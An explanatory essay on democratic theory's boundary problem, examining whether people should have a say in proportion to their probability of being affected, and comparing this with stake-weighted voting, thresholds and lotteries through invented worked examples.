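# Giving people a say in proportion to their probability of being affected

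## Who should have a say, and where probability comes in

In democratic theory, the boundary problem is the question of who belongs in the demos, the group entitled to take part in a collective decision. Even a free and honestly counted vote can leave out people who should have had a say. Many theorists answer that people should have a say in the decisions that affect them. But nobody may know before the vote who will be affected, and sometimes that depends on the result. One proposed solution is to give each person a say in proportion to the probability that the decision will affect them.

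### The boundary problem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius collects practical cases in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Only city residents could vote in Stockholm's local referendum on congestion charges, though many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. Sweden's elected parliament controlled the choice of site for the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood across the water from Copenhagen, with the whole city within 40 kilometres. The Danes would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident, but had hardly any influence over where the plant went.

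Holding a vote on who should vote leads to a regress, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan concluded in a pioneering 1983 article that democratic theory cannot itself settle disputes over boundaries. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think the regress is harmless because it arises only if a democratic decision must rest on rules that were themselves made democratically, and so on. As a counterexample, they imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair and equal part in deliberation. The people then deliberate and decide unanimously. Their decision seems democratic although nobody voted for the monarch's rule about deliberation, and even if the people would have voted it down.

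If that is right, a principle can define the demos without a prior vote. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three main candidates. A say might go to all and only those affected by a decision, those subject to it, or those who share national, social or cultural ties. Valentini doubts that any one of these principles fits every case.

### The all-affected principle

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government should have the right ..." Many theorists trace the modern all-affected principle to this sentence, but the idea is much older. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) cite a maxim from the Codex of Justinian that what touches all needs the approval of all.

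Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he went on to list its awkward consequences. People who vote together on schools might have to vote in separate groups on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim a larger say. Dahl also repeated a half-serious remark from a friend in Latin America, who said his people should take part in United States elections because the results affected his country so profoundly.

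The principle is still intuitively appealing. Icelanders should not decide what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use concerns Icelanders too if it destroys the ozone layer, as Arrhenius observed in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004).

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) starts from the usual full statement of the principle, that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects that person's interests. The "only if" excludes people who are not affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains why this matters. If a decision affects one thousand people, and a million others whom it does not significantly affect may also vote on it, the thousand all have a vote but the million can still outvote them.

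Not every effect on a person entitles them to a say. Someone may be so disgusted by a neighbour's reading or sex life that it really harms their well-being, but few would conclude that they should have power over the neighbour. Theorists therefore speak of being "relevantly" affected, but they disagree about which effects are relevant. Lagerspetz holds that only harms can create a right to take part, while Arrhenius also counts possible gains.

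"Having a say" is also broader than having a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the principle with the case of a woman who has four suitors. Her choice of husband matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that a say can be a vote, a veto, a right to make proposals, or only a right to join the discussion. The woman can have a veto while the suitors have the right to plead their case, which she is free to ignore.

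People can also have more or less of a say, which matters for any proposal to distribute it in proportion to something. One common measure is a person's chance of casting the deciding vote, which does not always rise with the number of votes they hold. If three people hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so the person with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others.

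Whelan and Dahl both pointed out that the principle, taken literally, would need a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts this but denies that it refutes the principle. A utilitarian can hold that the best laws are those that produce the most well-being without trying to calculate well-being before each act. Similarly, people can judge institutions by the all-affected principle while the institutions themselves use cruder rules. Some institutions already come fairly close to the ideal. Parent–teacher associations, for example, are normally open to the parents and teachers of one school. Dahl thought the same tendency to match membership to the people affected helped explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities.

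### When the affected depend on the decision

Arrhenius holds that we can identify the affected without a vote, but that we need a theory of which effects count and an analysis of what each course of action would do to people. The problem is that different courses of action may affect different people.

Lagerspetz reduces the difficulty to a case with two people, A and B, and two options. The first option would significantly change only A's situation, and the second only B's. If "affected" means that the option actually chosen changes one's situation (the outcome reading), then only A was entitled to vote if the first option wins, and only B if the second does. Nobody can know before the vote which of them is entitled to take part.

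This was Robert Goodin's complaint in an influential 2007 article. As Lagerspetz reports it, the question of who is affected often "can be answered only when the decision has been made". By then it is too late to hand out votes. This difficulty is decision-dependence, meaning that who is affected may depend on which option wins, and so on who was allowed to choose. David Miller, another political philosopher, describes the same circularity for a group choosing between a policy that would harm some outsiders and one that would leave them alone. To know whether the outsiders belong in the demos, the group would already have to know which policy it would adopt.

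Bad timing is only part of the problem. Lagerspetz does not specify what the two options do, so suppose one puts a landfill beside A's farm and the other puts one beside B's, and each farmer votes against the landfill beside their own farm.

- If A votes alone, the landfill goes to B, and B turns out to be the one who should have voted.
- If B votes alone, it goes to A, and A should have voted.
- If both vote and a coin breaks the tie, one of them has voted on a decision that left their situation unchanged, contrary to the "only if" half of the principle.

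So no way of dividing the vote between the two farmers is right, even in hindsight. If the landfill is replaced with a new well, which each farmer would like to have, the reverse happens. If A votes alone, A takes the well and thereby becomes the person who was entitled to vote, and the same goes for B. The principle was supposed to settle who votes, but it has no acceptable answer for the landfill and two for the well.

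Lagerspetz finds it plausible that both A and B have interests at stake whichever option wins. Some theorists include this idea in their definition, counting people as affected if the available options differ in value for them (the choice-situation reading). Others consider what someone could reasonably expect before the vote, which makes probability relevant.

### Three readings and two quantities

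Angell and Huseby note that a version of the principle has to specify whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or possibly affected. In the landfill case, these readings can give different answers. Only one farmer is actually affected, and that reading is ex post because we can't tell which farmer qualifies until the outcome is known. The probable reading is ex ante because it relies on what people can judge beforehand. If the council has all but settled on A's side of the valley, A is probably affected and B is not. On the possible reading, both farmers qualify, and so does anyone else whose land the council might conceivably have picked.

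"Probably" can be read in two ways here. It can set a threshold for having a say, as in Lagerspetz's full statement of the principle, under which competent adults have an equal right to take part when, and only when, a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. Or it can determine how much say each person gets, so that someone twice as likely to be affected gets twice the say.

The probability of being affected, p, is the chance, judged beforehand, that a decision will affect a person's interests in a way that counts. It reflects uncertainty about both which option will win and what that option will do to the person. The stake, s, is how much the person gains or loses if affected, and the expected stake is p × s. Comparing stakes between people requires a common scale for their gains and losses, and multiplying stakes by probabilities requires measuring their size, not just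 ranking them.

A plant like Barsebäck shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a parliament has an 80% chance of approving a nuclear plant on the coast, and rejecting it would leave everyone as they were. If the plant is approved, a neighbour of the site will certainly suffer from the construction noise, so the neighbour's p is 0.8. A fisher would have a 50% chance of losing part of the catch to the plant's warm water, so the fisher's p is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A resident of the city across the strait would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing home and health in an accident, so the resident's p is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. All the figures are invented, and the stakes are in arbitrary units.

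| Person | Probability p | Stake s | Expected stake p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.8 (1st) | 10 (3rd) | 8 (3rd) |
| Fisher | 0.4 (2nd) | 50 (2nd) | 20 (1st) |
| City resident | 0.0008 (3rd) | 15,000 (1st) | 12 (2nd) |

Each column puts a different person first. If these three divided a hundred votes by probability, the neighbour would get about 67, the fisher about 33 and the city resident less than a tenth of one vote. Dividing by stake would give the city resident more than 99. Dividing by expected stake would give the neighbour 20, the fisher 50 and the city resident 30. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a say should follow probability alone or expected stake, and the two are easy to confuse because a phrase like "how affected someone is" can mean either.

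### The positions in dispute

Theorists turned to probability because people can estimate the chance of being affected before a vote, when the actual effects cannot yet be observed. They also hoped it would keep the demos from growing to include everyone on earth, since most people have almost no chance of being affected by most decisions.

The idea has several versions and several rivals:

- Probability weighting gives each person a say in proportion to p, whatever the size of s. Arrhenius suggests it in a single sentence, as an alternative to including just those people who have something at stake in the choice.
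- Weighting by expected stake puts p × s in the place of p.
- Angell and Huseby weight votes by the degree to which a decision affects a person's interests, and take no stand on whether the effect has to be actual, probable or possible.
- Threshold inclusion gives an equal say to everyone whose p passes a set level, and none to the rest.
- Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take.
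- Possibilism, Goodin's position in 2007, gives a say to everyone who could possibly be affected. More recently Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, ties the vote to how frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain people's interactions with one another are.
- Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "actually affected" reading against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent.

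## The case for weighting a say by the probability of being affected

Arrhenius argues that defenders of the all-affected principle can adjust each person's influence to match the probability that their interests are at stake. He is replying to David Miller, who had given them only two options, both bad. If they tie the vote to a decision's actual effects, their reasoning becomes circular. If they include everyone whom the decision might possibly affect, the demos must include every human being. Arrhenius calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves out weighting by probability. For most decisions, he adds, "the vast majority of people will have no or close to no influence".

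### The rule and an example

He gives no formula, but the obvious one divides each person's probability by the sum of everyone's:

w_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

Here w_i is person i's share of the votes. Angell and Huseby use the same form for degrees of affectedness, where each person's weight is their own affectedness divided by the total. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one without changing the ratios between people, so the same rule could give each person p votes.

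Suppose a river board is deciding whether to build an embankment that may push floodwater downstream. A hamlet lies just below the site, a village further down, and a town near the river's mouth. All the numbers are invented, and everyone who is flooded loses the same amount.

| Group | People | p for each | Votes by p | Share by p | Equal votes if p is at least 0.5 | Equal votes if p is at least 0.1 | Equal votes if p is above 0 |
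|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 60% | 100% | 29% | 1% |
| Village | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 33% | 0% | 71% | 2% |
| Town | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Under threshold inclusion, the choice of threshold largely determines who controls the decision. At 0.5 the hamlet decides alone, and at 0.1 the village can outvote it. If everyone with any chance of being flooded gets an equal vote, the town controls the decision, although only about 20 of its 20,000 residents are expected to be flooded. Probability weighting requires no threshold and gives most of the votes to the hamlet, a sizable share to the village and a few to the town.

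### Reasons in favour

A threshold treats people just above and just below it very differently, even though their probabilities of being affected are almost the same. If the threshold is 0.1, someone with a probability of 0.101 has a full vote and someone with 0.099 has none. Under probability weighting, a small difference in probability makes only a small difference in votes, so a small error in estimating someone's probability changes their say only slightly. Everyone with a real chance of being affected also gets some say.

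There is also a reason to make the weight proportional to p rather than merely higher when p is higher. Suppose that each person a decision actually affects is owed one vote and everyone else is owed none. Before the decision, a villager with a one in five chance of being affected is owed an expected 0.2 votes, which is the weight the rule gives.

This match holds only on average. Across a thousand similar decisions, a villager would be affected about 200 times and would cast 200 votes in total, but as a fifth of a vote in every decision, including the 800 or so that did not affect them. Many individual decisions would therefore violate the "only if" half of the all-affected principle.

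Ordinary electorates may already roughly reflect people's probability of being affected. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman, 2022), Goodin argues that borders were once a rough way to include people who were likely to affect one another, because people dealt mostly with those who lived nearby. Goodin thinks borders now do this poorly, since people can be fairly certain of affecting others far away.

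### Fractional votes

The most direct way to apply the formula is to count a villager's ballot as 0.2 of a vote and a town resident's as 0.001. Unequal votes are workable. Lagerspetz notes that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and that English local voters could have up to six after an act of 1819. Defenders of those systems also justified unequal votes by unequal effects, arguing that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz thinks the systems were internally consistent but regards them as instruments of class domination.

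Probability weights would at least change from one decision to the next, so a person with a tiny vote on the embankment might have a large one on a bus route. But they would not even out over a lifetime, because someone whom many decisions are likely to affect would have more voting power in total than a recluse. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed fractional votes that would even out. As Angell and Huseby report, each person would get the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among the places and contests where they have interests.

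Some people would take a smaller vote as an insult. A conference proposal, *Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making*, tries to limit this problem. A randomly selected panel of citizens would work out which interests a decision may affect, and residents would enter their circumstances and values in confidential profiles. A computer system would then calculate everyone's voting weight from the panel's list of interests and the profiles. The weights would apply only to executive decisions, and citizens would keep equal power over legislation because the public tends to see equal political rights as a sign of equal moral worth.

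### Admission by lottery

A lottery could instead give some people a full vote and the rest none. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra (2021) defends a scheme in which a random draw before each election excludes all but a small sample of citizens. Those drawn must then prepare before they can vote, for example by discussing the candidates in small groups. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and the aim is to make the electorate better informed rather than to match it to who is affected. But the scheme could easily be adapted by setting each person's chance of being drawn equal to p, their probability of being affected.

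On average, the draw gives each person the same number of votes as the fractional method does. A town resident has a 0.001 chance of one vote and a 0.999 chance of none, so the expected number is 0.001. The draw would admit about 180 people from the hamlet, 100 from the village and 20 from the town, which are the totals in the table.

For the individual, though, the two methods are very different. With fractional votes, every town resident is certain to have a thousandth of a vote, which gives them little reason to study the question. With the lottery, about 20 residents have a full vote and a good reason to study it, while the other 19,980 or so have no vote, even if the river later ruins their homes. In a small group, the lottery might also admit nobody. The chance of this would be 12% if it drew from the neighbour, the fisher and the city resident in the nuclear plant example.

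One objection to the original scheme, which chooses voters by lot, is that it gives people only an equal chance of an opportunity to influence politics, when they are entitled to the opportunity itself. López-Guerra replies that people who complain of having no opportunity often mean that they had no chance of getting one, and that critics still have to explain why an equal chance is not enough. He also doubts that the winners would come to look down on the losers, since a non-voter can point out that the draw could have picked anyone and may pick the non-voter next time.

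That last answer is weaker when each person's chance of being drawn is proportional to p. The draw was 900 times less likely to pick a given town resident than a given hamlet resident. Still, the town resident can accept that the difference reflects where the water is likely to go, not anyone's rank, and that other decisions will give town residents the higher chance.

The enfranchisement lottery gives everyone equal odds, but *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* still denies that it is compatible with basic democratic principles. López-Guerra himself, comparing only expected consequences in the earlier *The enfranchisement lottery*, judged universal suffrage better on balance because people are more likely to see its elections as fair, which helps political stability. Odds that differ from person to person would probably make a lottery seem even less fair.

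### Votes and influence

Arrhenius wrote about matching *influence* to probability, and a person's influence is not always proportional to their number of votes. If many people vote independently and nobody has a large share, a person's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly proportional to their number of votes. But people who live in the same place often want the same thing. If everyone in the hamlet opposes the embankment, their 60% of the votes always decides the outcome, and the people who hold the other 40% have no influence.

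The board can avoid this by having everyone mark a ballot and then drawing a single ballot to decide the question, with each person's chance of being drawn equal to w_i. A person's chance of settling the matter is then exactly proportional to p, however the others vote. A united town would get its way about 7% of the time. But an option backed by 93% of the votes can lose to one ballot drawn from the other 7%, which few people would accept for an embankment.

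### Seats and weaker rights

The board could also give seats to groups. With 30 seats, the hamlet would get 18, the village 10 and the town 2. Lagerspetz notes that universities, hospitals and firms often let affected people take part through representatives of their group and not as individuals with equal power, though these organisations don't allocate influence by probability. Giving seats to groups is much simpler than calculating 20,700 separate weights, but it assigns everyone in a group the same p. A family on the village's lowest street may be four times as likely to be flooded as one on the hill, yet both share the same ten representatives. Someone also has to draw the lines between groups, which is a small boundary problem.

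Finally, a say need not involve a share in the final decision. Lagerspetz thinks that being significantly affected usually gives a person at least a provisional right to be heard. This can mean a right to be informed and consulted, to complain or appeal, or sometimes to demand that the decision-makers reconsider. These rights suit people with a low probability of being affected, but they are harder to divide than votes, since the board cannot hold a thousandth of a consultation. It would have to decide at what probability a person moves from being consulted to having a vote, so it would again need some thresholds.

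### Many small probabilities

Arrhenius is right that most people would have almost no influence individually, but it does not follow that they would have little influence together.

Suppose a decision is certain to affect all 5,000 people in a town and has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting each of the eight billion people elsewhere. If votes are weighted by probability, each resident gets one vote and each outsider gets a millionth of a vote. Together, the outsiders have 8,000 votes to the town's 5,000, or about 62% of the total.

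The outsiders hold a majority whenever their average probability of being affected is above 5,000 divided by eight billion, or about 1 in 1.6 million. The threshold is lower for smaller groups: a family of four would hold a minority of the votes on its own affairs if the average outsider had more than a 1 in 2 billion chance of being affected. So probability weighting, which was supposed to stop the demos from becoming global, gives the least protection to the most local decisions.

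The outsiders' majority of the votes does not guarantee them a win. To beat a united town, more than 81% of them would have to vote the other way. If the town split 60 to 40, about 56% of the outsiders would be enough to overturn its choice. Goodin expects the votes of people with no interest in a question to cancel out, but these outsiders do have an interest, however unlikely it is to matter, and they may well all share it.

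A defender of the rule can answer that the outsiders *should* hold the majority. Suppose the town is deciding whether its factory will keep making a food additive that people all over the world eat, and that causes a severe reaction in one person in a million. About 8,000 people elsewhere will be harmed, which is more than the town's whole population. If doctors could name them in advance, each would get a full vote and the town would still be in the minority. There seems to be no good reason to deny them those votes just because nobody knows yet who they are.

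Suppose instead that the town is deciding about a laboratory with a one in a million chance of releasing a germ that infects everyone on earth. Each outsider's probability of being affected is the same as before, and so is the expected number of people affected. But this time it is almost certain that no outsider will be affected, so the town has probably lost control of its own affairs to people the decision won't affect. The formula gives outsiders the same say over the laboratory as over the additive because it depends only on each person's own probability, not on whether the risks would come true together.

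Instead of drawing outsiders one by one, the town could hold a single draw that admits all eight billion with a probability of one in a million and otherwise admits none. Each outsider's expected vote would still be a millionth, but the town would almost always decide alone. Matching everyone's expected vote to their probability of being affected therefore does not determine who will control the decision.

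### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The town could disregard very small probabilities. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* defines a de minimis risk as one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. If the town ignored every probability below 1 in 100,000, no outsider would have a say.

This brings back a threshold, though a fairly mild one for each person, since someone just below it loses only a hundred-thousandth of a vote. The larger difficulty is that small risks can add up to a certainty. In the food additive case, every outsider's risk is below the threshold, but it is practically certain that thousands of them will be harmed. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, object that such a threshold either requires people to ignore things they should not, such as a person's certain death, or is useless to ordinary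 people with limited time and information.

The town might apply the threshold to the chance that *any* outsider will be affected. That would separate the two cases correctly, because the chance is close to 1 for the additive and one in a million for the laboratory. But the town would need to know how the risks are connected as well as how large they are. It would also have to decide which people to group together, since a risk may be negligible for each country but not for the world.

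Decision theorists similarly worry that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh any ordinary benefit. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to equally extreme choices or to circular preferences. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that every approach to such cases faces one of three serious problems, so keeping the small probabilities also has a serious drawback. The parallel with voting is only partial. Probability weighting ignores the size of the stakes and never gives anyone more than one vote, so the problem comes from the number of people rather than from enormous values.

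Smith suggests sorting risks by how abnormal their outcomes would be instead of how probable they are. This might separate the two cases without a probability threshold. It is not abnormal for one person in a million to react badly to an additive, while a release from a well-run laboratory might require several safeguards to fail at once. Smith answers three objections to this approach from Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

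Another reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is that they are often hard to estimate. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat the probability as zero. The argument fits the voting case well. At a probability of 1 in a million, the outsiders have 8,000 votes and a majority, but at 1 in 10 million they have only 800 votes and are a small minority. Hardly any evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, so the town would be handing over control based on a guess. The argument doesn't apply to the additive, where medical records might establish the rate quite accurately.

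The town could also weight each vote by the square of p, which would leave the eight billion outsiders with less than a hundredth of a vote in total. But a villager with a probability of 0.2 would get only 0.04 of a vote, and the 8,000 people whom the additive will harm would lose almost all their say.

Weaker rights avoid the arithmetic, because people who have only a right to be heard cannot outvote anyone, however many they are. This seems about right for the laboratory, where the town would have to listen to outside experts and governments before deciding. It seems too little for the additive, because the 5,000 people in the town would decide, while the 8,000 people the additive will harm would get only a hearing.

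## Likelihood alone or expected stakes

Probability weighting gives someone facing a likely nuisance more say than someone facing an unlikely disaster. The main alternative gives people power according to how much they stand to gain or lose.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the rival principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010): "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is the difference that the choice between the options makes to how well their life goes, so strong feelings about an issue do not by themselves give someone a stake.

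They think this explains many familiar arrangements. Citizens have roughly equal stakes in a national election, so equal votes are appropriate. People with no stake get no power, as the "only if" half of the all-affected principle requires. When only one person has a stake in something, such as their own beliefs, that person decides alone. On this view, individual rights and democracy follow from the same principle, whereas many theorists see rights as external limits on what a majority may do.

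Philosophers often argue that equal respect requires equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this argument works only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a great deal to lose. A country that settled every village's local affairs by national vote would show all villagers the same low level of respect.

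They make a similar argument based on autonomy. Equal power over everything would make people equally autonomous, but each would have very little control over their own life. People have more control if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them, and less over the rest.

Unequal votes have a bad reputation partly because John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme because knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still persuade voters, who then cast their own votes.

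The arguments from respect and autonomy support giving more power to people with larger stakes, but they don't require exact proportion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a theorem to argue for exact proportion.

### The theorem

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If I_i(x) is how well person i fares under option x, a prioritarian adds up f(I_i(x)) for everyone, where f is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The best option is the one with the largest sum.

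For each pair of options x and y, the theorem gives person i this many votes:

w_i = |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, weighted majority voting ranks the options exactly as the prioritarian sum does.

Suppose a council can pay for either a bus route or a car park, and f is the square root. The numbers are invented.

| Person | I with bus | I with car park | f with bus | f with car park | Votes |
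|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor resident | 25 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 for the bus |
| First rich resident | 81 | 100 | 9 | 10 | 1 for the car park |
| Second rich resident | 81 | 100 | 9 | 10 | 1 for the car park |
| Total | 187 | 204 | 23 | 22 | Bus wins 3 to 2 |

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Each person's votes equal what that person gains, measured by f, if their preferred option wins.
2. The votes for the bus therefore add up to everything its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for the car park add up to everything its supporters would lose if the bus won.
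3. The bus wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses.
4. Gains minus losses is the difference between the two prioritarian sums. Here 3 − 2 = 23 − 22. So the winner is always the option with the larger sum.

Ordinary majority voting can produce cycles, with one majority preferring A to B, another preferring B to C, and a third preferring C to A. Under the theorem's weights this can't happen, because each option has a single sum and each pairwise vote favours the option with the larger sum. But the weights have to be recalculated for each pair, because someone may care a great deal about the choice between A and B and hardly at all about the choice between B and C.

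One objection is that if a council knew everyone's stakes, it would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes measure how much a choice matters to someone, not which option they prefer. A council may know that a station redesign matters greatly to wheelchair users without knowing which design they would choose.

### When the effects are uncertain

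The theorem assumes the effects of each option are known. If they are uncertain, the council could work out each person's expected well-being and then apply f to it. The proof still works, because whichever option gives a person higher expected well-being also gives a higher value of f.

Or the council could apply f to each possible outcome and then take the average, but then the theorem can fail. Suppose one option gives a person 40 for certain, and the other gives an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble has the higher expected well-being, 50, so a self-interested person may vote for it. But the average square root is 5 for the gamble and about 6.3 for the sure thing. If so, the person's 1.3 votes go to the option with the lower prioritarian value.

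The two methods agree if f is a straight line, so that a unit of well-being counts the same for everyone. The weight is then the difference in expected well-being between the options. If one option would leave a person as they are and the other has a probability p of lowering their well-being by s, this difference is p × s, the expected stake.

### Affectedness without a theory of justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think stakes should be measured by a theory of justice, since otherwise the weights could work against justice. Angell and Huseby leave justice out of the weights. They measure how much a decision affects a person by combining how many of the person's interests it affects, how important those interests are, and how large the effect is.

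Angell and Huseby base their argument on autonomy. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each supporter's interest is larger than the other two's combined, votes weighted by stakes pass all three. Everyone then wins the vote they care about most and loses two that matter little to them. The example is convenient, and Angell and Huseby admit that real cases will often be messier.

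One objection to Brighouse and Fleurbaey is that a badly-off voter might use extra votes to elect a politician whose unjust policies leave the voter even worse off. The voter would then get still more votes and might re-elect the politician. Their theorem rules this out only by assuming that people vote in their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that voters make mistakes and hope that public deliberation will correct the factual ones, but the theorem can't guarantee that it will.

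Angell and Huseby also point out that people disagree about justice, and that a democracy should let them settle such disagreements together. Weights based on one theory of justice settle the matter before anyone votes. In the bus route example, the car park would win by 38 votes to 21 if f were a straight line, so a council that picks the square root has in effect already picked the bus.

Another of their objections seems not to apply to the theorem, whose weights measure the difference a decision makes to each person. They take a person's stake to be the gap between how well off the person is and how well off they should be. A badly-off person whom a decision barely affects could then outvote a better-off person whose whole future depends on it. Under the theorem, if a decision would take one person from 100 to 64 and another from 25 to 24, the difference in square roots gives the first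 person 2 votes and the second about 0.1.

### How much the weights can guarantee

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, studied how much well-being a group can lose when ballots show only how people rank the options. Their measure, called distortion, is the largest possible ratio of total well-being under the best option to total well-being under the winner.

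Their main example is a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings and so more affordable housing. Suppose 10% of residents are renters who would each gain 100 if the proposal passed, and 90% are homeowners who would each gain 1 if it failed. The homeowners win, which produces a gain of 90 per hundred residents, while passing the proposal would have produced 1,000. This ratio grows with the renters' stakes, so without information about stakes the distortion has no limit.

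With two options, votes can be weighted by stakes by giving each person votes equal to the difference between their utilities from the two options. This is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule with a linear f, so the option with the higher total utility always wins.

Suppose each person votes for their favourite of m options, and each vote counts in proportion to how much the voter values that option. The winner must receive at least 1/m of the weighted votes, so it gives its supporters at least 1/m of the value everyone would get if they could all have their favourites. No option can give people more than that total, so the best option is at most m times as good as the winner, which means the distortion is at most m.

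No voting rule that chooses the winner without chance can guarantee a distortion below m − 1, however stakes are measured. Two groups of voters may have the same stakes and fill in the same ballots, even though one values its second choice almost as much as its first and the other considers its second choice worthless. Choosing the winner partly by lottery can lower the limit to roughly the square root of m. Many common voting rules can elect an option that nobody ranks first, and their distortion has no limit even when the stakes are known exactly.

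Flanigan and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimates. If the estimates overstate some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ compared with other people's, the limit rises by at most a factor of δ. Rough estimates can therefore be very useful. If Cambridge estimated the renters' stakes at 10 instead of 100, the renters would still win, by 100 votes to 90. But in the worst case, an error that large could elect an option worth only a tenth as much as the best one.

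### Where probability and expected stakes disagree

Suppose a council must send lorries either down a main street or along a lane below an unstable slope. If they use the main street, each of its 1,000 residents has a 0.9 chance of losing 1 unit of well-being from the noise. If they use the lane, each of its 50 residents has a 0.1 chance of losing 500 units in a landslide. The council is equally likely to choose either route, which halves everyone's probability but doesn't change the ratios, so the table omits this halving.

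| Weighting | Main street's votes | Lane's votes | Where the lorries go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1,000 | 50 | Lane |
| Probability | 900 | 5 | Lane |
| Expected stake | 900 | 2,500 | Main street |

Probability weighting sends the lorries along the lane, where the expected loss is 2,500 instead of 900. It also gives the lane's residents 0.6% of the votes, compared with 4.8% if everyone's vote were equal.

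A defender of Arrhenius's proposal can say that its purpose is to give a vote to each affected person, not to produce the most well-being. The lorries would disturb about 900 people on the main street and harm about 5 on the lane, so on this view the principle requires 900 votes to 5. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the main reason for using probabilities. If someone with only a slight chance of being affected should have less of a say, it is unclear why someone who would be only slightly affected should not.

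Expected stakes have a serious drawback when the probabilities are tiny. In the earlier laboratory example, outsiders already held 8,000 votes to the town's 5,000. If each outsider would lose 1,000 times as much from infection as each resident has at stake, the outsiders' total rises to 8 million votes.

The two weightings can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the council is considering closing a street to cars, and a shopkeeper there has an even chance of gaining or losing 10. The closure is certain to affect the shopkeeper, so probability weighting gives a full vote. But the expected *change* is zero, so with a straight-line f the theorem's weight is zero too. The expected stake, p × s, is 1 × 10 = 10, because it measures the size of an effect regardless of direction. It matches the expected change only when all the possible effects on a person go the same way.

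The right number depends on what the shopkeeper knows. A shopkeeper who has studied the customers may know which way things will go, even if the council doesn't. In that case, the stake is 10, and the council should use p × s. If nobody knows, the shopkeeper's vote would be a guess, and the theorem gives no reason to count it. But the decision will certainly change the shopkeeper's life, so the argument from autonomy still supports giving the shopkeeper a say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's arguments can therefore conflict under uncertainty.

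### Reasons to leave stakes out

Comparing stakes is difficult because someone has to decide how many nights of lost sleep are as bad as losing a home, and Goodin warns that people who are simply asked about their stakes will exaggerate them to get more votes. Probability weighting is easier to use because it requires only deciding which effects count and estimating how likely they are. That doesn't make it fairer, though, and Flanigan and colleagues' results suggest that even crude estimates of stakes are often much better than none.

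Another worry is that rich people could buy votes by acquiring more interests. Britain once had a similar system, in which people who owned property in several constituencies could vote in each of them. Goodin notes that these plural voters made up over 6% of the electoral register in 1911.

Angell and Huseby reply that someone can lose a lot of money without having much at stake. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a few poor people's way of life depends. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, for example, someone who loses 1,000 out of 10,000 has about a hundred times the stake of someone who loses a million out of a billion. They add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. This point strengthens their reply but brings back some of the priority for the worse off that they criticise in Brighouse and Fleurbaey. They accept that some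 rich people will still have more influence than some poor people. Probability weighting would have the same result, since a person with property in many places is likely to be affected by more decisions.

Finally, a threshold might replace a measure of stakes. The council could count only significant effects and then weight votes by their probability. The lane's residents would get all the votes if losing 1 unit doesn't count as significant, and 5 out of 905 if it does. No threshold gives them a share close to the 74% they would have under expected stakes. A threshold works well only if the effects above it are all about the same size.

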